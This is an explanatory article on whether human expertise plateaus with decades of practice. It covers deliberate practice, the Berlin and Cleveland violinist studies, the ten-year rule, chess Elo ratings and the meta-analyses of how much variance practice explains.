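# Returns to decades of practice and whether human expertise plateaus

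## What practice, expertise and a plateau are, and how they are measured

The psychology of expertise is the study of how people become very good at difficult things, such as playing the violin, diagnosing illness or winning at chess. In almost every field that psychologists have examined, beginners improve quickly, often from one day to the next, while people with years of practice improve slowly or seem to stop. Psychologists have argued about those later years since the end of the nineteenth century. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, lists three debates: whether the flat stretches in trainees' progress are real, whether learning has a final limit, and why so many experienced people settle below the level they could reach.

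"Practice" has several meanings in this debate. It may mean simply doing the activity, such as playing a weekly club game. Many studies count structured practice, which is any organised activity meant to improve performance. Deliberate practice is narrower still. The learner works on one specific aspect of performance, with feedback and repetition, so someone can play weekly club games for thirty years and do almost no deliberate practice. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who made the term famous, had music academies in mind. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes how master teachers there instruct students one at a time and help them set goals for the hours they then spend alone.

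### Three questions that need different evidence

Three questions about expertise are easy to confuse: why some people are better than others, how much one person gains from more practice, and whether long practice still brings new concepts or only refines old ones. A good answer to one may be useless for answering another.

Most of the well-known disputes are about differences between people, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, call a major topic in fields from education to sports science. A researcher typically estimates how many hours each person in a group of musicians or chess players has practised, then computes the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in performance that is associated with the differences in hours.

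That share is not the return to practice, meaning the amount by which one person's performance rises with another hour or year of it. A made-up case shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose that at two music schools every hour of practice adds 0.01 points to a pupil's mark. Everything else about the pupils (talent, health, earlier teachers) spreads their marks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and has nothing to do with how much they practise. Write b for the gain per hour, s for the standard deviation of the hours and t for that of everything else. Then

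variance explained = b²s² / (b²s² + t²)

At a strict school, where pupils all practise for much the same time and the standard deviation of practice time, s, is 100 hours, practice explains 1/(1 + 100) of the variance in skill, or about 1 per cent. At a lax school, where s is 1,000 hours, it explains 100/(100 + 100), or half, even though an hour of practice adds the same amount of skill at both schools. If every pupil practised for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even if it had produced all of that skill.

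To measure the return to practice, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Comparing beginners with veterans is a poor substitute because the people who quit may have been the ones who weren't improving, a distortion known as selective dropout. For repeated measurements, the psychologists Clarke and Hunt recommend fitting a curve with a starting point, a rate of change and an asymptote, the level that the curve approaches but never passes. Even good estimates of everyone's gains don't settle whether people become more alike or more different as they practise, since all of them may gain from another thousand hours while the gap between them widens. *New Developments in Understanding Skilled Performance* treats this question as one of the field's enduring issues.

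It is harder to study whether practice still brings new concepts, because performance is only indirect evidence of what someone has in mind. A typist who goes from sixty words a minute to eighty may not have had a single new idea. New ideas may also develop without immediate improvement. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* reanalyses two classic studies of individual performance and finds flat stretches, and even declines, that ended in sudden jumps. People may have been inventing a new method during these periods.

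### Expertise, chunks and concepts

Experts are commonly defined either by reputation or by results. By reputation, an expert is someone whom the public or other professionals treat as a reliable authority, usually after long experience. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* uses results, defining expert performance as superior performance that a person can reproduce on tasks representative of the field. For example, chess masters nearly always beat recreational players in tournaments, and medical specialists are far more likely than advanced students to diagnose a disease correctly. The definition by results is the useful one here, because treating long experience as proof of expertise would assume an answer to the question of whether experience keeps improving people.

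Much of what experts acquire consists of chunks, which are familiar patterns that memory stores and recognises as single units. Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, distinguish two ways of forming them. In deliberate chunking, a person groups or recodes material on purpose. For example, someone might recode the sixteen binary digits 0000011110010011 as the number 1939, and then as the start of the Second World War, so that they have one idea to remember instead of sixteen symbols. Automatic chunking is unconscious and continuous, and researchers think it is how chess players come to recognise a familiar cluster of pieces at a glance. It is much harder to observe because the players cannot list their chunks, so experimenters infer them from pauses in speech or from eye movements.

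A concept is a mental category or abstraction that lets a learner predict or act in many situations. In chess, a king behind three particular pawns is a chunk, whereas king safety is a concept because it applies even to positions the player has never seen. The nearest technical term in psychology is "schema", which Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, define in terms of classes of typical situations that call for a similar response. The difference shows when people sort problems, which experts group by abstract principle and novices by surface detail, according to the review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*. The boundary between chunks and concepts is not sharp, but a learner could keep acquiring chunks for decades after learning their last new concept. Counts of known words or chess patterns are therefore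 only partial evidence of growth in concepts.

### Plateaus and asymptotes

A plateau is a stretch of continued practice in which performance no longer rises measurably. It may be temporary or final, whereas an asymptote is final by definition. While performance is flat, a temporary plateau looks the same as an asymptote.

Lynette's blog post *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?* retells an early study of deliberate practice in which a volunteer tried to repeat strings of digits after hearing them. He began with seven, the usual number, and got to 18 by grouping digits, then stopped improving. A curve fitted to his scores at that point would have put his limit not far above 18, but this turned out to be a limit of his first method. He then worked out a way of remembering groups of groups, and after more than 200 hours of practice in all he could repeat nearly 80 digits. Gobet and colleagues describe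 a computer model of another such feat, with 106 digits, that has four levels: single digits, chunks such as running times, groups of chunks, and clusters of those groups.

A cleverer method might not overcome every plateau. The digit task is simple, and its structure allowed people to combine groups into larger groups. But a plateau alone is weak evidence of an asymptote. Stronger evidence requires either a reason for the limit or a long record of failed attempts to get past it.

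### The Elo rating and what it leaves out

Chess supplies some of the best long records of skill, thanks to a rating system that the Hungarian-American statistician Arpad Elo devised. The system turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction. If a player leads an opponent by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, works through a player rated 1950 who meets one rated 1750. The lead is 200, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect some 76 points and the weaker one 24.

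After each game, each player's rating changes by their actual score minus their expected score, multiplied by a factor K. Under the rules of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023), K is 20 for most established players below 2400, 40 for newcomers and most juniors, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. If the 1750 player wins and both players have a K of 20, the winner gains about 15 points and the loser drops about 15.

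Ratings enter these formulas only as differences. If every player became stronger overnight by the same amount, expected scores and results would stay the same, and no rating would change as a result. Conversely, *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (Regan, Macieja and Haworth) notes that the order of players today would be identical if FIDE had added 1,000 to every rating at the start. A milder version of the problem is common among juniors. Sonas (2023), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report to FIDE, quotes the chess master Douglas Bryson on juniors who mostly play each other. They all improve but only exchange points, so their ratings do not show the improvement until they play outsiders. According to the University at Buffalo notes, a whole region could be 200 points underrated and its ratings would still work soundly as long as it stayed isolated.

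Chess ratings can also shift when FIDE adjusts the scale. On 1 March 2024 it raised every rating between 1000 and 2000, so that a player on 1000 moved to 1400 and a player on 1900 to 1940 without any improvement in skill. Sonas had recommended the increase because established players had been losing points to underrated newcomers for more than a decade. An adult's rating could fall in that period even if they played as well as ever.

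Move quality measures how close a player's moves come to those a much stronger program would choose, so it doesn't depend on an opponent's rating. Regan and colleagues ran a chess program over historical games, recorded how much worse each move was than the program's choice, and converted the error rates to the Elo scale. Howard Staunton would have been at or near the top of a rating list in the 1840s, but his play in his major matches rates 1940, the level of a good club player now. Most of the elite tournaments they examined from 2006 to 2010 rate near 2700 or above.

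When Regan and colleagues compared games from the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s, they found that players with the same rating made moves of about the same quality. Elo ratings can therefore track absolute skill for decades, although the formula does not guarantee it. Move quality is also an imperfect measure. Players make more errors in sharp positions than in quiet ones, so a player who seeks out complications will look worse than one who avoids them.

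### Why improvement might stop

A plateau can come about in at least seven ways, and several of them may act on one person at once.

The task may have a ceiling. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly in an afternoon, and further practice brings no improvement. In chess, people remain well below the ceiling. On the scale that Regan and colleagues built, play without any error would rate about 3570, and only thirteen people have ever passed 2800. Other tasks have a low ceiling because events are too hard to predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites the political scientist Philip Tetlock's long study of experts who forecast political events years ahead. The experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and more practice would hardly have helped them.

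A plateau may mean that the learner's capacity is full. In the blog post *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests that similar memories blur together once there are too many, which is why gold and silver are easier to keep apart than yttrium and ytterbium. If so, someone who can take in no more of one subject should still be able to start an unrelated one at the normal speed. Alexander's evidence is slender. He cites an acquaintance who could learn at most twenty words of one language a day, but could learn another twenty of a second language the same day.

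Forgetting may offset learning. Someone who learns 20 new facts a week and forgets 2 per cent of what they know each week will level off at 1,000 facts, because they then forget as many as they learn. More frequent review would raise this plateau. Alexander sees a problem with forgetting as a full explanation, because each review makes a memory last longer, so over decades a professional ought to build up a store of facts that never fade.

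Practice does not always come with feedback. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new puzzle each time and may never find out. Sotala, drawing on the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, argues that practice in jobs like intelligence analysis gives people little information for correcting their mistakes.

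Performance may plateau because effort falls. Ericsson (2006) argues that in everyday activities, people aim for a satisfactory level and, once they reach it, perform almost automatically and lose control over the details. Expert performers work against that automaticity. On this account, people plateau because they are content with their level, and returning to deliberate practice should end the plateau.

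Ageing of the body and brain is the hardest cause of a plateau to isolate, because years of practice and years of life increase together. A pianist whose playing stays level from 45 to 60 may have learned nothing, or may have learned a good deal and lost as much to slower fingers. Only comparisons between people who started at different ages, or who practised different amounts at the same age, can begin to separate the effects of practice from those of ageing.

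Finally, experts may stop improving because their community has no more to teach them. As Lynette remarks, a student can learn in a year the calculus that Newton had to invent, but someone at the front of a field has to find the next technique alone. The volunteer who memorized digits spent much of his 200 hours looking for techniques in this way. If this is what holds experts back, a new method from outside should improve the performance of many of them at about the same time, including some who had been stuck for years.

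Not all the causes of a human plateau would apply to a machine. A program that learned roughly as the brain does, and ran for thousands of years of its own thinking time, need not age or lose interest, and its owners might add memory when it filled up. Low ceilings and missing feedback would limit it much as they limit people. Sotala expects AI systems to form roughly human-like mental representations because he thinks those of human experts are, in a sense, the optimal solution to their problems, though he also thinks AI could go well beyond human ability. People might still recognise such a machine's concepts if human experts level off because they are close to the best concepts available. But if experts level off because they age, forget or run out of teachers, the machine could develop concepts that no human has had time to reach.

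## The Berlin violinists and the ten-year rule

In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton wrote that a beginner in training normally improves quickly, then gains less each day until he reaches a maximum fixed by heredity. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) proposed instead that practice explains nearly everything. Their article became one of the most cited in psychology, and its main evidence is a study of thirty violin students.

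### Thirty violinists in West Berlin

Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin nominated 14 violin students they thought could have international careers as soloists. Ten took part, and Ericsson and colleagues called them "the best violinists". The researchers chose another ten, matched to the first for age and sex, from the students the professors considered merely good. The last ten came from the department of music education, which was easier to get into and mostly trained teachers. The students were 23 years old on average and had begun at about eight. All of them had played for at least ten years, so length of experience could not explain why some played better than others.

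The researchers asked each student how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. Students can do more solitary practice whenever they like, whereas lessons and concerts depend on other people. Of the 30 students, 27 gave solitary practice their highest rating for relevance to their progress. The researchers multiplied each weekly figure by the number of weeks in a year and added up the years, stopping at age 18 so that activities at the academy would not affect the comparison.

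By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras recalled an average of 7,336 hours by the same age, almost as many as the best students. The gap was much wider in a second study, of pianists, where twelve expert students had practised for an average of 7,606 hours by 18 and twelve amateurs for 1,606.

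All these totals rely on the violinists' memories. As a check, the violinists kept a diary for a week, in blocks of fifteen minutes. They practised about five hours a week less than they had estimated, but the three groups overestimated by similar amounts, and students who gave high estimates generally did practise more. The diaries could not confirm what a 23-year-old remembered about practising at eleven. They also showed that the best and the good violinists now both practised about 24 hours a week, so any difference in practice between those two groups came from earlier years.

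The groups' practice totals also overlapped a good deal. The test results in the article imply that a violinist's total typically differed from the group's average by about 2,200 hours, as much as the gap between the averages of the best and the good. If the totals followed a bell curve, a good violinist picked at random would have practised longer than a randomly picked violinist from the best group about one time in four.

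Ericsson and colleagues concluded from this and from a review of other fields that differences in ultimate performance can "largely be accounted for by differential amounts of past and ...". They rejected "any important role for innate ability", with height as the main exception, though they thought heredity might affect how much hard practice a person can stand. They calculated that a good violinist would need five extra hours of practice a week for more than eight years to catch up with the best.

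The design could not establish that practice caused the difference. A child who learns easily may enjoy the violin more, attract better teachers and practise more as a result. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to test whether the most talented children practise most. They argued against that possibility on the grounds that practice is hard and not much fun, so people keep it up only because they see it working. This argument is not fully convincing, because a child who improves more with each hour has more reason to keep going.

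### How 7,410 hours became 10,000

The figure of 10,000 hours comes from the same violinists when they were slightly older, as the best group had averaged about that much practice by early adulthood. In his bestseller *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned the average into a threshold and called it the magic number for expertise. Harwell and Southwick trace the idea's spread beyond psychology as far as a hit song by Dan + Shay and Justin Bieber.

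Ericsson and Harwell disowned the rule. They pointed out that no evidence supports a magic number, that Gladwell counted public performances and paid work as practice, and that winners of international piano competitions have practised for about 25,000 hours. But Ericsson was partly responsible for the rule. Hambrick and colleagues quote a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article in which he and his co-authors said that even the most gifted need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, before they win international competitions.

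The Berlin data do not support treating 10,000 hours as a threshold. The figure is a group average, so some players in the group will have practiced far less. The study also did not compare how well a violinist played just before and just after the ten-thousandth hour.

### The replication in Cleveland

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study at the Cleveland Institute of Music. They took more than four years to recruit 13 violinists for each group, compared with ten in the original study. Professors again nominated the best and the good students. The less accomplished violinists came from the music department of a neighbouring university with lower admission standards.

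The main change was that the new study was double-blind. The interviewers did not know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists did not know the study's purpose or that there were groups. In Berlin, the researchers had explained the purpose before the interviews, and nothing in their article indicates that the interviewers were unaware of who the best players were. An interviewer who expects the best players to have practised a lot can easily lead them to give higher estimates without meaning to. Macnamara and Maitra also registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before they saw the data.

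| Hours of practice alone by age 18 (average) | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland the good violinists had practised more on average than the best, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the best violinists had practised less than the average good one. One of the best had practised only 3,978 hours by age 18, while one of the good violinists had practised 21,268. But the less accomplished group was thousands of hours behind both groups, as in Berlin.

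In the Cleveland replication, practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in skill. Macnamara and Maitra put the share in the original study at 48 per cent and conclude that the effect is real but much smaller than Ericsson had claimed. The difference is probably smaller than that, because the averages and test results from 1993 imply a share of about 38 per cent when all three groups are included, as they were in Cleveland. The new estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 44 per cent, because the study had only 39 violinists. The order of the top two groups did not replicate, which is more damaging to the original theory.

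The discrepancy could be due to bias in the Berlin interviews or to chance, since the groups were so small. Macnamara and Maitra also suggest that their violinists may have been better players overall. They had successfully entered more than eight competitions on average, compared with about one for the Berlin violinists, and practice may explain less of the difference between players at very high levels. But even if practice time no longer predicts who plays better, each violinist may still be improving with every additional hour.

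### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson usually answered critics by saying that they had counted the wrong kind of practice. He and Harwell made this case at length two months after the replication appeared, though their main target was an analysis that pooled many studies. For practice to count, they required feedback, repetition, and a qualified teacher who trains the learner individually. The teacher also had to convey a goal the learner could hold in mind, such as how a passage should sound, and supply an exercise for reaching it.

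Ericsson and Harwell distinguish deliberate practice from two other kinds. Purposeful practice is working on one's weaknesses without a teacher, and naive practice is just doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends. The distinctions are sensible, because a violinist probably gains less from an hour of playing a favourite piece from start to finish than from an hour on the four bars that keep going wrong. A study that counts both hours equally will underestimate the benefit of the second.

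Ericsson did not stick to the strict definition. Hambrick and colleagues collected his statements spanning 27 years. In 1993, he said that the teacher designed the practice. In 1998, he said it could be designed by "a teacher or the performers themselves", and a 2007 paper on typists repeated this. By 2015, he again required a teacher to supervise and guide it. In a study of Scrabble players, Ericsson and his co-authors first presented the players' training as the activity that best fitted the theory. According to Macnamara and Maitra, he later rejected the same study as a violation of his original definition, when critics included it in their pooled results.

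The Berlin study defines deliberate practice strictly, as activities that a teacher designs, but its interviewers asked the violinists only how long they had practised alone. Macnamara and Maitra therefore asked about both. By 18, the best violinists in Cleveland had done 6,251 hours of teacher-designed practice, the good ones 6,821 and the less accomplished 2,799. These hours explained 23 per cent of the variance, slightly less than hours of practising alone did, and the players considered them slightly less relevant to their progress. At least among these violinists, using the strict definition did not reproduce the original result.

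The choice of definition matters even more for people with decades of experience, because few of them still have a teacher who plans their week. Under the strict definition, most surgeons, novelists and chess masters do almost no deliberate practice after their training, so their careers provide no evidence of what thirty years of it would achieve. The looser definition includes many more careers, but it also counts a great deal of practice that may not be very good.

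### From chess masters to composers

The ten-year rule is older than the Berlin study. In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody on record had become a chess grandmaster without about a decade of intense preparation. They guessed that a master has spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours on the game, and a strong club player between 1,000 and 5,000. They attributed the long preparation to the amount a player has to learn, which they compared to the vocabulary of an adult native speaker.

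The psychologist John R. Hayes looked for the same delay in composers. Ericsson and colleagues report that he found an average of about twenty years between the start of musical study and a composer's first outstanding work. Since most composers start very young, this might show only that children do not write masterpieces, so Hayes also compared composers by starting age. Those who began before six took 16.5 years, those who began between six and nine took 22, and those who began after ten took 21.5. If childhood were the only obstacle, the late starters should have needed the least time, because they were older when they began.

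In chess, late starters needed less time to reach grandmaster level. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) cites figures on grandmasters from the Soviet author Nikolai Krogius. Players who had learned the game at six or seven had their first result at grandmaster level after about 16 years, while those who had learned at 13 or 14 needed about 12. The early starters still got there younger, at about 23 rather than 25. The number of years needed evidently depends on how those years are spent, and a seven-year-old may do very little serious study in a year.

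The rule also has exceptions. Bobby Fischer took a year less than it requires, which its supporters did not consider a serious problem. Magnus Carlsen is harder to reconcile with the rule, because he became a grandmaster at 13 and said he had hardly played before he was eight, which leaves about five years. Sergey Karjakin had the title at 12 years and seven months. The rule no longer holds for chess when measured in calendar years, though these cases could still fit a rule about hours, since five years at four hours a day is about 7,300 hours.

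Ten years of practice also takes a musician further than it once did. When Tchaikovsky asked two of the greatest violinists of his day to play his violin concerto, both refused because they considered it unplayable. Ericsson and colleagues note that it is now part of the standard repertory. Today's students get further in the same number of years because their teachers know how to play the piece, and probably not because they have better hands than those two violinists. The level at which one generation of experts stops may therefore be well below the limit of what people can learn to do.

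### Chess players in Buenos Aires

Chess offers a better test of such rules than music because players have ratings. Gobet and Campitelli gave a questionnaire to 104 Argentine players, from weak amateurs to three grandmasters. For each year they had played, the players reported how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had spent studying or playing with others, including in tournaments. Old rating lists showed when the stronger players had reached 2200, the usual standard for a master.

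Thirty-four players had reached master level, after 11,053 hours of practice on average, which is close to the bottom of the range that Simon and Chase had guessed. But the fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, nearly eight times as long. Other players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

The average of 11,053 hours leaves out those players because they never succeeded. It measures only how long success took for those who achieved it, so a beginner who treats it as a forecast will be too optimistic.

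The players also differed widely in their hours of solitary study, which a defender of deliberate practice might say are the only hours that should count. Gobet and Campitelli found an average of 4,325 hours and a range from 728 to 16,120, so the slowest master had studied alone for 22 times as long as the fastest. The players differed more on this measure than when tournament games were included. Faulty memories must explain some of the spread, but it is hard to believe that they explain all of it.

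The players' ratings also followed a rough formula, which explained about 36 per cent of the variance:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player ever had a coach

Every tenfold increase in hours is associated with another 243 points. By this formula, a player with 2,000 hours should be about 73 points stronger than one with 1,000, but a player with 11,000 hours should be only 10 points stronger than one with 10,000. The formula compares different people, so it is at best a hint about what one player gains from more practice. It also can't be used to tell whether players level off, because the researchers converted the hours to logarithms before fitting it, and a logarithm never stops rising.

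Starting age also mattered. About one in four players who took up serious play by the age of 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Ericsson attributes such gaps to the extra hours that early starters accumulate. But in Buenos Aires, players who had become serious earlier had higher ratings even after the researchers allowed for total practice. An earlier study by the psychologist Neil Charness and his colleagues found no such effect in a different group of players, so the question remains open. If the Buenos Aires result is right, an hour of study at ten improves a player more than the same hour at thirty, and the return to practice falls with age as well as with experience.

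The most direct evidence about levelling off comes from following the Argentine players through their careers. According to Gobet's *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Expertise*, after three years of serious play the future masters already had higher ratings than players who would end up one class lower, although they had not practised more. The weaker group then improved little despite much further practice. Because a rating measures standing among rivals, these players may have got somewhat better along with everyone else, but they were not catching up.

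### What a minimum time can and cannot show

A minimum time to reach the top of a field is evidence that the skill takes a lot of learning. If nobody in a large field has done it in under five years, talent alone is not enough. This evidence is strongest when many people have tried hard and had every incentive to be quick, as in chess. The minimum also gives people planning a career a rough lower limit on how long reaching the top will take.

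The ten-year rule gives a minimum time for becoming an expert, but no information about what happens afterwards. Two chess players could both become grandmasters in their tenth year, with a rating of 2500. One might stay at 2500 for the next forty years, while the other gains five points a year and finishes at 2700, among the best in the world. The rule would be equally true of both, since they took the same time to become experts.

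The classic studies stop too early to tell these cases apart. The Berlin students were 23, and the practice totals the researchers compared end at age 18. Hayes's count stops at the first outstanding work, so it doesn't show whether a composer's later music was better. The Berlin researchers also had data on ten experienced orchestra players, whose average age was 50, but used it only to compare how much they had practised in their youth. Nobody tested whether these players performed better at 50 than they had at 30, or asked whether they had learned to hear anything new in the music.

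The ten-year minimum also doesn't explain why expertise takes that long. People might spend all ten years learning new concepts, or they might equally learn the main concepts in three years and then build up speed, memory and thousands of familiar patterns. A composer may also have to wait for an orchestra willing to play the piece. The apprenticeship lasts ten years in each case, but the prospects for improvement in the following decades are very different.

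### Arrested development

Ericsson accepted that most people level off, but denied that they have reached a limit. He argued that their development is arrested because they let their performance become automatic as soon as it is good enough, often within weeks or months.

Ordinary work gives people few chances to practice their weaknesses. In an example from Ericsson and colleagues, a baseball player may face between five and fifteen pitches in a three-hour game, with perhaps one or two that test a particular weakness. In three hours of good practice, he could face several hundred pitches. Mistakes at work can also have serious consequences, so people rely on methods they trust. Experienced users of computer programs, for instance, tend to use a few familiar commands and never learn the more efficient ones.

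On this theory, experts avoid the trap by refining their mental picture of what they are trying to do. A violinist imagines how a phrase should sound, plays it, hears the difference and tries again. As her ear improves, she notices faults she could not hear a year ago and can work on those too. If this process had no natural end, deliberate practice could keep producing improvement for decades, and at least some of that improvement would be in hearing new distinctions rather than playing faster.

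The best evidence that a plateau can be broken comes from ordinary workers. In one study from the early twentieth century, typesetters with about ten years of experience received a bonus for higher output and improved by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks. Experienced telegraph operators also became much faster when a promotion depended on it. Ten years in a job had clearly not taken these people to their limit. However, some of the gain may have come from effort rather than skill, since a bonus encourages both. The typesetters also had plenty of room to improve because they had never been trying to become the best in the world.

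The theory is much harder to test on people who have been trying all along. The weaker players in Buenos Aires kept practising and still stopped gaining on the masters. A supporter can reply that their practice was not deliberate, because chess players mostly train without a teacher. But if every plateau is taken as proof of the wrong kind of practice, no plateau can count against the theory. A fair test would take experts who have not improved for years, give half a demanding programme designed by a good teacher, and see whether they outperform the other half and keep improving.

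Ericsson and colleagues cite training studies in which people gained essentially nothing from practising more than four hours a day, and they found that eminent writers and scientists tend to keep similar hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours take about seven years, and forty years yield some 58,000. After the first decade, an expert can multiply their total practice by at most five or six during the rest of a career. If gains are roughly logarithmic, those later decades will add less than the first ten years did, even for someone who keeps up the same hours.

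The theory is least useful at the highest level of achievement. Ericsson and colleagues distinguish expert performance, which means mastering a field's existing knowledge, from eminent performance, which means adding to it. Teachers can train people to expert performance, but eminent performance by definition goes beyond what any teacher can yet teach, so deliberate practice in the strict sense is not available to a player or scientist who has to find new concepts alone. Ericsson and colleagues expect deliberate effort to raise the chance of such a discovery, but they don't estimate whether that chance is higher or lower in the fourth decade than in the second.

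## The meta-analyses: how much of the difference between people practice explains

Studies of 30 violinists in Berlin or 39 in Cleveland are too small to settle how much of the difference between people is associated with practice. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool many studies by converting each result to a common scale, called an effect size, and averaging the effect sizes. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald carried out the first formal meta-analysis of the subject in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014). They screened 9,331 articles and kept 88 studies, with 157 effect sizes from 11,135 people.

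Each effect size was a correlation between people's accumulated practice and their performance, and the average was 0.35. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so practice explained about 12 per cent of the variance in performance between people. Only 10 of the 157 correlations were negative, meaning that people who had practised more tended to perform worse, and chance could account for eight of those.

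The shares varied greatly between fields:

| Field | Effect sizes | People | Variance explained, as first published | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

Some publications give the total as 12 per cent and others as 14 because the researchers revised their figures in a correction, *Corrigendum* (2018). They have since given the average correlation as 0.38. The revision slightly lowered the figure for games and slightly raised those for the other fields.

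Neither total means much on its own, because both depend on which fields researchers happened to study. Half the people in the pool came from education, and most of those were university students whose performance was measured by a course grade or grade average. Ericsson and Harwell objected that nobody can separate a student's work in one course from more than a decade of earlier schooling. The sample for professions is too small for a firm conclusion, with only 321 people, including programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers.

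### How the studies measured practice and performance

Macnamara and colleagues counted any structured practice, whether or not a teacher had designed it. For 132 of the 157 effect sizes, people recalled their practice in an interview or questionnaire. For the other 25, they or a computer logged it as it happened.

Practice explained 20 per cent of the variance in studies that used interviews, 12 per cent in those that used questionnaires and only 5 per cent in those that used logs. Macnamara and colleagues presume that logs are the most accurate method and suggest that better measurement might shrink the effect further. This inference is shaky because, according to Ericsson and Harwell, nobody has kept diaries on aspiring experts throughout their development. A log therefore covers only part of the practice behind a skill, and a few months of practice could hardly explain much of an ability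 that took ten years to build.

Practice also explained more of the variance where researchers compared groups, such as amateurs and professionals (26 per cent), than where they used an objective score, such as a chess rating (8 per cent). Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because comparing two distant groups leaves out everyone in the middle and makes the correlation look stronger than it is in the whole population.

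Macnamara and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that practice mattered more in predictable tasks, where the situation changes little while the person plans and acts. Practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Practice may help less when no two occasions are alike. But luck also plays a larger part in unpredictable tasks, so a single measured performance may be a poor guide to someone's skill.

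The unexplained part of the difference includes everything that a count of hours leaves out, such as the quality of the teaching, the age at which someone started, faulty memories of past practice and luck on the day. It can't simply be called talent, though some sports scientists have cited these results as evidence that the other factors are largely hereditary. Ability does seem to be one of the factors. Macnamara and colleagues cite a study of pianists in which working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind, predicted how well they sight-read unfamiliar music, even after allowing for practice. It mattered as much for pianists who had practiced for thousands of hours as for beginners.

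### A stricter selection of studies

Ericsson and Harwell re-examined the same 157 effect sizes and kept only 14. They dropped course grades and coaches' ratings of their own players, because neither is an objective measure of superior performance that a person can reproduce. They also dropped studies that tested people on something other than what they had practised for, such as sight-reading for pianists who had trained as soloists. Finally, they required that people had practised alone or under a teacher's individual supervision, which ruled out team training.

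Some of the totals they removed combined very different activities. For one study of athletes, the original meta-analysis had combined several activities, including watching the sport on television and individual coaching. State-level athletes had watched the sport on television for nearly twice as many hours as international athletes, while the international athletes had received eight times as much coaching.

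The average correlation in the 14 remaining cases was 0.54, so practice explained 29 per cent of the variance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 40 per cent. Much of the rise came from leaving out all the effect sizes from the professions and all but one from education. The one that remained came from a study of spelling contestants. In games, practice explained 25 per cent, about the same as before. In music it explained 50 per cent, but this figure is based on three effect sizes, two of which come from the Berlin study of violinists and pianists.

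Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error. If people misremember their hours at random, or perform unusually well or badly on the day of the test, the observed correlation will be weaker than the true one. The standard correction uses the reliability of each measure, which is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of practice × reliability of performance)

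With reliabilities of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, the correlation rises from 0.54 to 0.78, and the variance explained from 29 to 61 per cent. On these figures, practice accounts for most of the difference between people, as Ericsson had claimed since 1993.

Hambrick and colleagues replied that the answer depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the 61 per cent falls to 46, and if both are 0.9, it falls to 36. They also pointed out that the criteria had shifted considerably, since seven of the eight effect sizes the reanalysis classed as deliberate practice came from studies Ericsson had rejected in 2014 for not meeting his definition.

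Hambrick and colleagues applied the same correction to all five formal meta-analyses of the question. These were the ones already described, a later one on sports, a review of music by Platz and colleagues, and another reanalysis, by Miller and colleagues, of the 2014 data.

| Meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Variance explained | If both reliabilities are 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, 2014 (revised figures) | 157 | 14% | 23% |
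| Music, 2014 | 14 | 37% | 58% |
| Sports, 2016 | 63 | 20% | 32% |
| Miller's reanalysis of the 2014 data | 70 | 16% | 25% |
| Ericsson and Harwell, deliberate practice only | 8 | 31% | 49% |

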